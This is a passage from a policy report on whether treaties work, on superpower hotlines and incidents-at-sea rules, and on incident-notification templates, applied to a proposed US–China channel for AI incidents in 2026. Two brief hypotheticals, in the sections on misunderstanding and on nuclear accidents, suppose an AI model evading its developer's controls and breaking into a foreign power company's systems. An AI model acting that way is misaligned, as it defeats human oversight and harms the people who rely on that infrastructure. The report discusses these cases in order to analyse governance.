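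Later treaties are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START I cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by about 40 percent, both without formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because they should be compared with what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties, and the political system that had been building those weapons was disappearing.

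This answer fits START I, which the two presidents signed a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved, better than the INF Treaty. It is also hard to refute, because whenever rivals accept deep limits without enforcement, one can say that they must have stopped wanting the weapons.

Another possible answer is that enforcement existed without being written down. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai draws from Downs and colleagues' work the lesson that each superpower expected some punishment for a dramatic violation, and that this expectation helped keep both compliant. An agreement between the United States and China would probably have to work this way, since no court or agency could compel either country to comply.

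Trade is the best case for the theory because the same rules became deeper over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the members collectively authorized sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, deepened the commitments and made retaliation against violators almost automatic. Downs and colleagues believe that countries would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

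Even so, they concede that new technology, shifting prices, domestic political change and new ideas have produced more cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They recommend enforcement partly because governments know how to use it, whereas nobody knows how to change another country's preferences on demand.

### The view that most violations are not deliberate

Chayes and Chayes belong to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school. They think nobody can measure compliance, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They instead assume that states tend to keep their treaties, and give reasons to find this plausible. Officials spend years negotiating a text that their own government can accept. Once it is in force, following it becomes routine, and any official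 who proposes to break it must persuade the rest. Breaking a promise also provokes more anger than the same act would if no promise had been made.

When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually find one of three causes.

*Ambiguity.* Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had put radars as far as 400 kilometers from the border, which was arguably still "on the periphery" of its territory. The United States tested parts of a space-based missile defense under classified rules, which its own lawyers had written to show that the tests complied with the ABM Treaty and which Soviet lawyers never saw.

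Some countries fail to comply with an agreement because they lack the capacity. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires members to report how much of these chemicals they consume. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported in full. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.

*Time.* A treaty may require changes in industry or law that take years, so a snapshot shows failures that later disappear.

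The remedies are therefore clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. Perfect compliance is unnecessary. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to American highways, where the average driver may go ten miles an hour over the limit and the police tolerate it.

A US–China agreement on frontier AI would face problems of both ambiguity and capacity, since the two governments use different names for the technology and private companies do most of the development. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons program had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, even though both countries had unusually strong reasons and means to stop such sales. A government could likewise sincerely accept a limit on AI training and still fail to notice that one of its companies had exceeded it.

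But the managerial explanation does not fit every violation. A lack of technical help does not explain why navies built ships heavier than they announced. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on European air pollution had a clear text and gave its members enough time, yet the more capable ones complied no better than the others.

Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from ships as a success. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged 3 to 30 times the legal amount. A 1978 agreement required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, to keep the water from mixing with oil. Compliance became almost perfect. An inspector in port could see whether the tanks were there, which supports the managerial emphasis on openness. Port officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about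 $20,000 a day. Because the new rule introduced easy inspection and a stiff penalty together, the case doesn't show which mattered more.

### How selection distorts both readings

The selection effect is easiest to see in the managerial case. It raises the rate of compliance and also makes the remaining violations look innocent, since the states most tempted to cheat stayed out. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge part of this when they write that a state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, and that negotiators often settle for looser terms when they doubt that others will comply. They expect compliance for these reasons, but Downs and colleagues think the same reasons make a high compliance rate unimpressive.

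Selection bias also affects the evidence for enforcement. A government that plans to cheat has good reason to reject a treaty with penalties, so the members of such treaties may be unusually law-abiding, and their compliance could be wrongly attributed to the penalties. The bias can also run the other way if negotiators add penalties mainly where they expect violations. The shortage of deep agreements may not be due to weak enforcement either. Some governments may not want the limits, and better enforcement would give them another reason to refuse.

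Downs and colleagues note that most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, and they cite research concluding that the treaty mainly codified what polluters were already prepared to do. But companies may have made those cuts because they expected a treaty. If so, the negotiations changed behavior, and a comparison that starts at ratification misses that change.

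### What happened when researchers pooled the evidence

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, was the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the researchers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The meta-analysis covered 53 treaties.

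The studies measured different outcomes, such as child labor, migration and human rights ratings. To combine them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A large Z is strong evidence that an effect exists, but the effect may be small. Suppose one treaty cuts child labor by 2 percent with a standard error of 1, and another cuts it by 20 percent with a standard error of 10. Both have a Z of 2, although the second estimate is ten times as large.

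The team sorted the treaties into six areas: environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime affairs, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty and was associated with an increase in child labor, while GATT was associated with a decrease. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for breaking them.

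The review also compared treaty provisions for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results.

This finding favors Downs and colleagues over the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency. But Nautilus quotes Poirier as saying that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. One explanation is that countries can retaliate over trade without a clause that permits it. Downs and colleagues report that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT, independently of anything GATT did.

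Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of participants, which is encouraging for a US–China agreement. But Poirier wonders whether small groups do better because their members are already like-minded, which the United States and China are not. The researchers also found the strongest effects when they measured from a treaty's signing, weaker effects from ratification, and none from entry into force. They infer that negotiation and public attention may matter more than legal obligation. If they are right, a political commitment might achieve much of what a treaty does. But governments may also sign when they have already begun to change, in which case the treaty's measured effect would include changes that were already under way.

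The review is weak evidence about arms control. It left out agreements between only two countries, including SALT I, the INF Treaty and START I in their original US–Soviet form. These are among the closest precedents for a US–China agreement. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or lacked rigorous study. Security treaties are especially hard to study this way because nobody can count the wars or nuclear accidents that a treaty prevented, whereas trade economists have decades of figures from many countries.

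Some human rights scholars also dispute the choice of outcome, arguing that it is too narrow to judge a treaty only by the acts it forbids. In their view, governments mostly torture people to suppress dissent, so studies should also examine how a treaty affects dissent. A similar problem could arise in judging a dialogue on AI, if its main effect were on what officials believed about each other.

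The recommendation on enforcement is also hard to apply to two rivals, because an agreement between two parties ends if one expels the other. The only penalty left is retaliation, and each government must convince the other in advance that it would retaliate.

### Weighing the odds against the effect

A government choosing between forms of agreement needs to consider how likely each is to succeed and how much danger it would remove. The table compares a duty to report AI accidents with a cap on computing power for training, using numbers invented for illustration.

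| | Duty to report accidents | Cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments conclude it | 80% | 10% |
| Chance that they keep it | 90% | 60% |
| Share of the danger it removes if they keep it | 2% | 40% |
| **Expected reduction in danger** | **0.8 × 0.9 × 2% = 1.44%** | **0.1 × 0.6 × 40% = 2.4%** |

Here the cap has the higher expected value, although governments are one-eighth as likely to agree on it as on the reporting duty. If the chance of agreement on the cap were 5 percent, its expected value would fall to 1.2 percent, below that of the reporting duty. The two would have equal expected value if that chance were 6 percent.

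A broken cap might also do harm by letting the cheater overtake a rival that had slowed down. If it increased the danger by 30 percent, a cap with the original 10 percent chance of being agreed would reduce the danger by an expected 0.1 × (0.6 × 40% − 0.4 × 30%) = 1.2 percent, again less than the reporting duty would.

The selection effect changes the third row. If governments would have reported most accidents anyway, so that the duty removes 0.5 percent of the danger instead of 2 percent, its expected value drops to 0.36 percent. A cap with a 1.5 percent chance of being concluded would then match the duty, if we ignore the harm from a broken cap.

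Nobody knows the true figures for AI, and the history of compliance helps us estimate only some of them. Evidence that states maintain hotlines and meet reporting duties belongs in the second row. To justify choosing such an agreement over a cap, its supporters also need evidence for the third row, such as examples of accidents that governments would otherwise have hidden or crises that a hotline call defused.

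## Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

Rivals can end up in a war that neither wants. Confidence-building measures make this less likely by helping each side distinguish an accident or a routine military movement from an attack. Both sides can benefit even if they remain hostile and keep their weapons, as long as both want to avoid an accidental war.

Suppose a ship's captain sees 1,000 approaches by rival aircraft, one of which is a real attack. If pilots on a tenth of the harmless flights dive at the ship to annoy or test the crew, there will be about 100 harmless dives, and a nervous gunner could fire during any of them. If both navies forbid mock attacks, and pilots break the rule on only one in 1,000 flights, there will be about one harmless dive for every attack. But each remaining dive is more alarming, because the chance that it is an attack has risen from about 1 percent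 to about 50 percent. Rivals therefore need both rules against mock attacks and a quick way to explain violations.

### The hotline and the nuclear accidents agreement

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. The line used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages left less room for mistranslation and gave leaders time to think before they answered.

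The two governments first used the line in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later, Soviet Premier Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting, and Johnson responded by moving American warships closer to Syria. Leaders also used the hotline during later wars, including those in South Asia in 1971 and the Middle East in 1973. It is hard to show that any of these messages prevented a war, because the governments could also have communicated, more slowly, through their embassies.

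In the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Each also promised to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its territory toward the other, and to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

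These promises depended on governments being willing to admit embarrassing failures. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported several incoming American missiles. The duty officer judged it a false alarm, and the outside world learned of the episode only in the 1990s.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The negotiators needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion between naval staffs, away from political attention. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

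According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching its vessels. Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects toward the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger shipping or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to cover nonmilitary ships.

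Ships also use agreed signals to explain what they are doing. One signal means that a ship is towing survey equipment, so a rival captain knows why it cannot turn quickly. After an incident, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés in each capital, and their delegations meet every year to review the incidents.

Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. Improving relations between the superpowers could explain part of the drop. But relations were poor again by 1985, when US Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, quotes Lehman as saying that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at an annual meeting under the agreement, "those practices stopped." The Americans also changed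 how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

The annual meetings nearly stopped in 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement around an American ship, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim the United States had breached the agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings of earlier visits. According to Winkler, the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

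The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. The dispute was over whether the Americans had a right to be there, which better signals would not have settled. In 2016 Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The two navies still held their annual meeting in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). The European Leadership Network lists similar agreements between Moscow and several other NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey.

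### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Staff work around the clock, mostly passing on standard messages required by other agreements, such as notice of a missile launch. Leaders do not use the centers to negotiate. Frequent use keeps the link working and the operators in practice, whereas a line reserved for emergencies may go years without being tested by a real event.

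Some of these exchanges have continued after larger agreements collapsed. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia fired a new type of missile, able to carry nuclear warheads, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Both governments said that Russia had warned the United States shortly beforehand through the risk reduction channel. The warning made Washington less likely to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, but it did not prevent the strike.

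In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use the centers for messages about cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Messages about AI incidents could similarly go through an existing channel, but no comparable pair of centers links Washington and Beijing.

### The American record with China

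The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defense ministries in 2008. In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular talks on safety at sea. Many of its provisions came from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title to avoid Cold War associations.

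The first serious test came in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. That September, after the crisis had ended, the two militaries held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement to discuss how to avoid such collisions.

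In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined. Less than six weeks later, Russian fighter jets harassed an American drone over the Black Sea and one struck its propeller, forcing the Americans to bring it down. Austin spoke to the Russian defense minister the next day, even though the United States was arming Ukraine.

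China has also suspended scheduled talks to show displeasure. It canceled the maritime meetings in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to reopen military talks in November 2023. A year later the Chinese defense minister refused to meet Austin, the first such break since the talks resumed (Robertson 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

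### Why a line can go unanswered

Sometimes nobody at the other end of a hotline has the authority to answer. A Chinese officer who picks up the phone during a crisis risks saying something that the Communist Party leadership has not approved. Silence may therefore mean only that the leaders are still deciding, though it can also be a deliberate show of resolve.

China also has a substantive objection. It regards American reconnaissance near its coast as the real problem, and rules that make these flights safer may encourage more of them. People often compare such rules to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Suppose a flight is worth 3 to the United States, in arbitrary units, and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision whose harm to the United States would be 4,000. The expected loss is 4, so the United States does not fly. If safety rules halve the risk, the expected loss falls to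 2 and the flight becomes worthwhile. China loses secrets to every flight, so the rules leave it worse off.

The argument is weaker if the flights would continue regardless of the danger. The United States resumed reconnaissance off the Chinese coast about five weeks after the 2001 collision, which suggests that the risk of another collision did little to deter it. In that case, safety rules would protect Chinese pilots too. China seems to have accepted part of this reasoning, since in 2014 and 2015 it agreed with the United States on rules of behavior for encounters between ships and between aircraft.

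The United States and the Soviet Union had more in common at sea than the United States and China do. Both Cold War superpowers sent their fleets around the world and wanted free passage. UNCLOS Debate, a website on the law of the sea, reproduces an argument that American and Chinese readings of that law are "diametrically opposed", so a copy of the 1972 agreement would not suit them. The argument includes the outdated claim that China lacks an ocean-going navy, but its point about law still matters, because navies that disagree about who may enter an area will also disagree about which behavior there is provocative. A navy-to-navy agreement would also not cover the Chinese coast guard and maritime militia, which are involved in many of the confrontations.

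### Proposals for AI and autonomous craft

War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that the Russian pilots' actions around the American drone over the Black Sea would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. Pilots may take more risks around a drone because they are unlikely to kill anyone. The absence of a crew can also make retaliation less likely. In 2019 President Trump called off strikes on Iran, saying they would have killed far too many people in response to the loss of a drone.

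If an autonomous craft rams a ship, the other side also has to guess whether someone ordered the collision or the software failed. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS (2021), used the 1972 agreement as a precedent for a proposed international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) took up confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, where American and Chinese forces meet most often. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that governments should act now, while the technology is mature enough for military use but they can still influence its form. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, favors confidence-building measures partly because it considers a blanket ban on AI unrealistic.

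An agreement of this kind could give autonomous craft their own signals. A vessel might use lights or radio to show that no human is steering it, that it has lost contact with its operators, or that it will defend itself if another ship comes too close. The other side's software would have to recognize the signals too, since two machines could collide or open fire before anyone could make a call. Governments would also be tempted to lie. A navy could label a remotely controlled boat as autonomous to frighten off rivals, who might fear that it would shoot automatically. And after a deliberate ramming, a government could blame the software. A rule holding the owner responsible however the craft was steered would make that excuse less useful.

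An article in Lawfare uses the agreements of 1963 and 1971 as models and proposes either an "AI hotline" for both civilian and military systems or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents over existing communication lines. One advantage is that governments could do either without first settling their dispute over chip exports.

The United States and China had not concluded an autonomous incidents agreement by December 2026. Their earlier efforts on military AI were separate. According to Lawfare, the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and China proposed its own global AI initiative that October. More than fifty governments have endorsed the American declaration, but China has not.

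Work on ordinary military communication has moved further. After the September 2026 summit, the two governments pledged to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, alongside the new channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that they would sign a memorandum "as soon as possible". Officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In mid-November, Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profile*, cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing talks on the memorandum.

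The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, and their navies held the annual maritime safety meeting in Shanghai the same week. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes both events but mentions no signed memorandum or rules for autonomous craft. In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which does not mention AI.

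In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest building on the maritime talks. They propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterward. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would take part, while existing defense channels would handle military AI in the physical world. They conclude from the record that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find it useful. The survival of the maritime talks since 1998 supports this, but their narrow scope did not prevent China from suspending them in 2022 in a dispute over Taiwan.

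### Dangers that do not come from misunderstanding

These measures can help only when one government might misread another. Suppose an American company lost control of a model, which then broke into a Chinese power company's computers. A call from Washington could make Beijing less likely to treat the intrusion as an act of war, provided American officials knew what had happened and Chinese officials believed them. But the call would not stop the model or repair the safeguards that had failed. And if criminals used a model to develop a biological weapon inside one country, governments might have no misunderstanding to clear up. The case for starting with hotlines is therefore strongest if the main danger from AI is a war between the great powers, and much weaker if it is losing control of the models.

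## Duties to notify other countries of incidents

A notification duty commits governments to tell other countries about incidents, which gives those countries a chance to protect themselves. A hotline alone doesn't oblige either government to call, so two governments can keep one working without using it to report incidents.

### What a duty has to specify

A promise to report "serious incidents" leaves almost everything open. Negotiators have to settle eight points:

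1. the trigger, meaning which incidents count
2. who decides whether an incident meets it
3. the deadline, and when the clock starts
4. what the report must contain
5. who receives it
6. what the recipient must keep confidential
7. what follow-up the reporting country owes
8. what happens if a country stays silent.

The trigger for notification is especially hard to write for AI because people count AI incidents so differently. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, recorded about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Huxiu's *What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a Stanford count of 362 for 2025. A government that forwarded every incident would send more than 20 reports a day using the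 OECD's count and about one a day using Stanford's. Many of these incidents concern matters such as privacy, which a foreign crisis center does not need to hear about immediately.

A 24-hour deadline for notifying other countries can start when a company notices a problem or when a ministry finishes assessing it, and weeks may pass between the two.

Three existing agreements offer templates. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from 1986. The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, cover outbreaks and other health emergencies. Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation covers aircraft accidents.

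| | Nuclear accidents | Health emergencies | Aircraft accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country | Any event that gets a yes to at least two of four questions; a few diseases always count | Death, serious injury or major damage, or a serious incident that nearly led to an accident |
| Who decides | The country responsible for the facility | The country where the event happens | Normally the country where the aircraft came down |
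| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the country has assessed the event | With minimum delay; a preliminary report within 30 days |
| Content | Time, place and nature, then the cause, the size of the release and its likely spread | Cases, laboratory results, source, measures taken | Aircraft, place and circumstances, then a full investigation report |
| Recipient | Countries that may suffer effects, and the IAEA | WHO | The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and usually the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
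| Confidentiality | The reporting country may mark information as confidential | WHO can withhold reports from the public at first, and publish them if the danger justifies it | Public final report; protection for cockpit recordings and witness statements |
| Follow-up | Answers to questions from affected countries | Continuing updates, and replies when WHO asks about a rumor | An investigation that the other countries can join |
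| Consequence of silence | No penalty | No penalty, but WHO can act on other sources | No automatic penalty, though ICAO audits members' procedures |

### Nuclear accidents

Governments negotiated the nuclear convention within months of the Chernobyl disaster, and its trigger reflects the concerns of Chernobyl's neighbors. A country need not report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, however many people it harms. The convention lists the civilian and other facilities it covers, such as power stations, and countries may choose whether to report accidents elsewhere, including those involving nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would report weapons accidents, but they accepted no obligation to do so.

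The convention has worked best when nobody could have hidden the accident. Japan informed the IAEA about Fukushima on the day the tsunami struck in March 2011, while television stations were broadcasting pictures of the flooding. A better test came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked European governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Scientists from many countries later concluded that the ruthenium most likely came from the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, which Russia denied. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so even if Mayak was the source, Russia could have argued that the convention did not apply because the release lacked "safety significance" abroad.

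The gap for military accidents has also mattered. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials said the Russians had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile. Russia disclosed little, and several Russian stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data.

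In both cases, other countries noticed because radioactive material drifts and instruments can identify it. That gives a government a reason to report early, since other countries may find out anyway. An AI model that evades its developer's controls inside a company's own data center gives off no such signal.

### Disease outbreaks and the start of COVID-19

The health regulations use a more flexible trigger. Officials ask four questions about an event:

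- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. The test doesn't rely on a list of known diseases, so it can cover a new one, and it can apply before the danger has crossed a border. However, each country applies the test to itself and may do so leniently. The country has 48 hours to assess urgent reports that reach the national level and then 24 hours to notify WHO.

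COVID-19 shows how much the details of a duty to notify matter. WHO first learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019, from a statement about pneumonia cases that its China office noticed on the Wuhan health authorities' website, rather than from a formal notification. It asked China for details on January 1, and Chinese officials supplied them on January 3, describing 44 patients. Countries must give at least an initial reply to such a request within 24 hours, so China's was late. It is harder to settle whether China was also late in notifying WHO. If national officials first learned of the cluster on December 30 or 31, the 48 hours allowed for assessment and the 24 hours allowed for notification ran to January 2 or 3, regardless of how much time local officials had already lost.

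The more damaging delays came afterward. The Associated Press later found that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a Shanghai professor published it without official permission on January 11. Chinese authorities did not confirm until January 20 that the virus was spreading between people. A duty to send only a first alert would not have covered the genome or the spread between people. China maintains that it informed WHO promptly and regularly from January 3.

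WHO's right to use outside sources still proved valuable. After its staff read about the Wuhan outbreak on a website, WHO could ask about it without waiting for a government to report it, but it could not enter a laboratory or compel an answer.

### Aircraft accidents

Annex 13 has a different purpose, which is to help every airline and manufacturer learn from each crash. Its drafters therefore made prevention the sole objective of an investigation, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the aircraft came down leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the country of its operator, each send a representative, so the manufacturer's experts work beside the investigators even when their governments are on bad terms.

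This arrangement has survived much hostility. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators took part in the investigation and helped read the flight recorders in Washington. China released preliminary findings within 30 days. But it published no final report in the next three years, although the annex asks for one within 12 months if possible.

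Cooperation is weakest when the government caused the crash. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, and denied it for three days. Investigators did not read the flight recorders until July. Canada and Ukraine, which had lost many citizens, rejected Iran's final report because it did not explain why the missile crew had fired.

Prompt information can also fail to prevent the next accident. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and a month later investigators published a preliminary report describing the faulty sensor readings and automatic nose-down commands. Regulators let the model keep flying, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

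All three templates have gaps in their coverage of military incidents. The nuclear convention makes reporting weapons accidents voluntary, and the Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft. The health regulations cover events of any origin, but the United States accepted them with the understanding that it need not send notifications that would undermine its armed forces. An AI agreement would probably contain a similar exception, which would exclude some of the incidents that another government is most likely to mistake for an attack.

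### Reporting AI incidents to the OECD and the EU

International AI incident reporting already exists, but not between rival governments. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including what happened, when, whom it harmed and what kind of system was involved. Countries that use it can compare their records. The OECD also distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. But the framework is voluntary and sets no deadline for reporting, and China is not a member of the OECD.

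The European Union's AI Act creates a legal duty and places it on companies. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets deadlines for the first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
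- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A separate part of the Act covers incidents with high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

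The AI Office could therefore learn of an accident at an American company before the Chinese government does, and perhaps before the US government. But the Office must protect trade secrets, and the Act does not require it to warn China.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, and the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the talks. The two governments announced a channel five days after the proposal. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the proposed channel would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, and that Bessent did not explain how it would work.

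An incident earlier that year shows why such a channel might help. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN published the story on September 18. Huxiu's writer infers from the dates that the near-miss led to the channel, but neither government has connected the two. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

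The White House announced the channel late on September 25, and Beijing published its own statement the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the one-sentence American commitment: the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". In its page-long statement, which Wu called "light on details", Beijing promised the same incident channel and dialogue.

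Of the eight points, these texts settle only who receives a report, and only to the extent that each government will tell the other. They do not even create a clear duty to report, since two countries can set up a channel without promising to use it. Chinese officials seem to have known this. In *What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue?*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the negotiations who said that time had been very short and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. The account listed what those specifics should be: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do when a country fails to report. It also called for a common scale of risk first, because two governments that disagree about what counts as a "major risk" cannot coordinate their response to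 one.

The United States and China disagree most about who decides whether an incident poses a serious threat to national security. According to Huxiu, they had not settled this, and China did not want one side to set the threshold alone. Under all three older templates, a country classifies events on its own territory, so an American proposal that let Washington classify Chinese incidents would go further than any of them.

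On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who warned that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent also expected the talks to cover checks on models before release and human control over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

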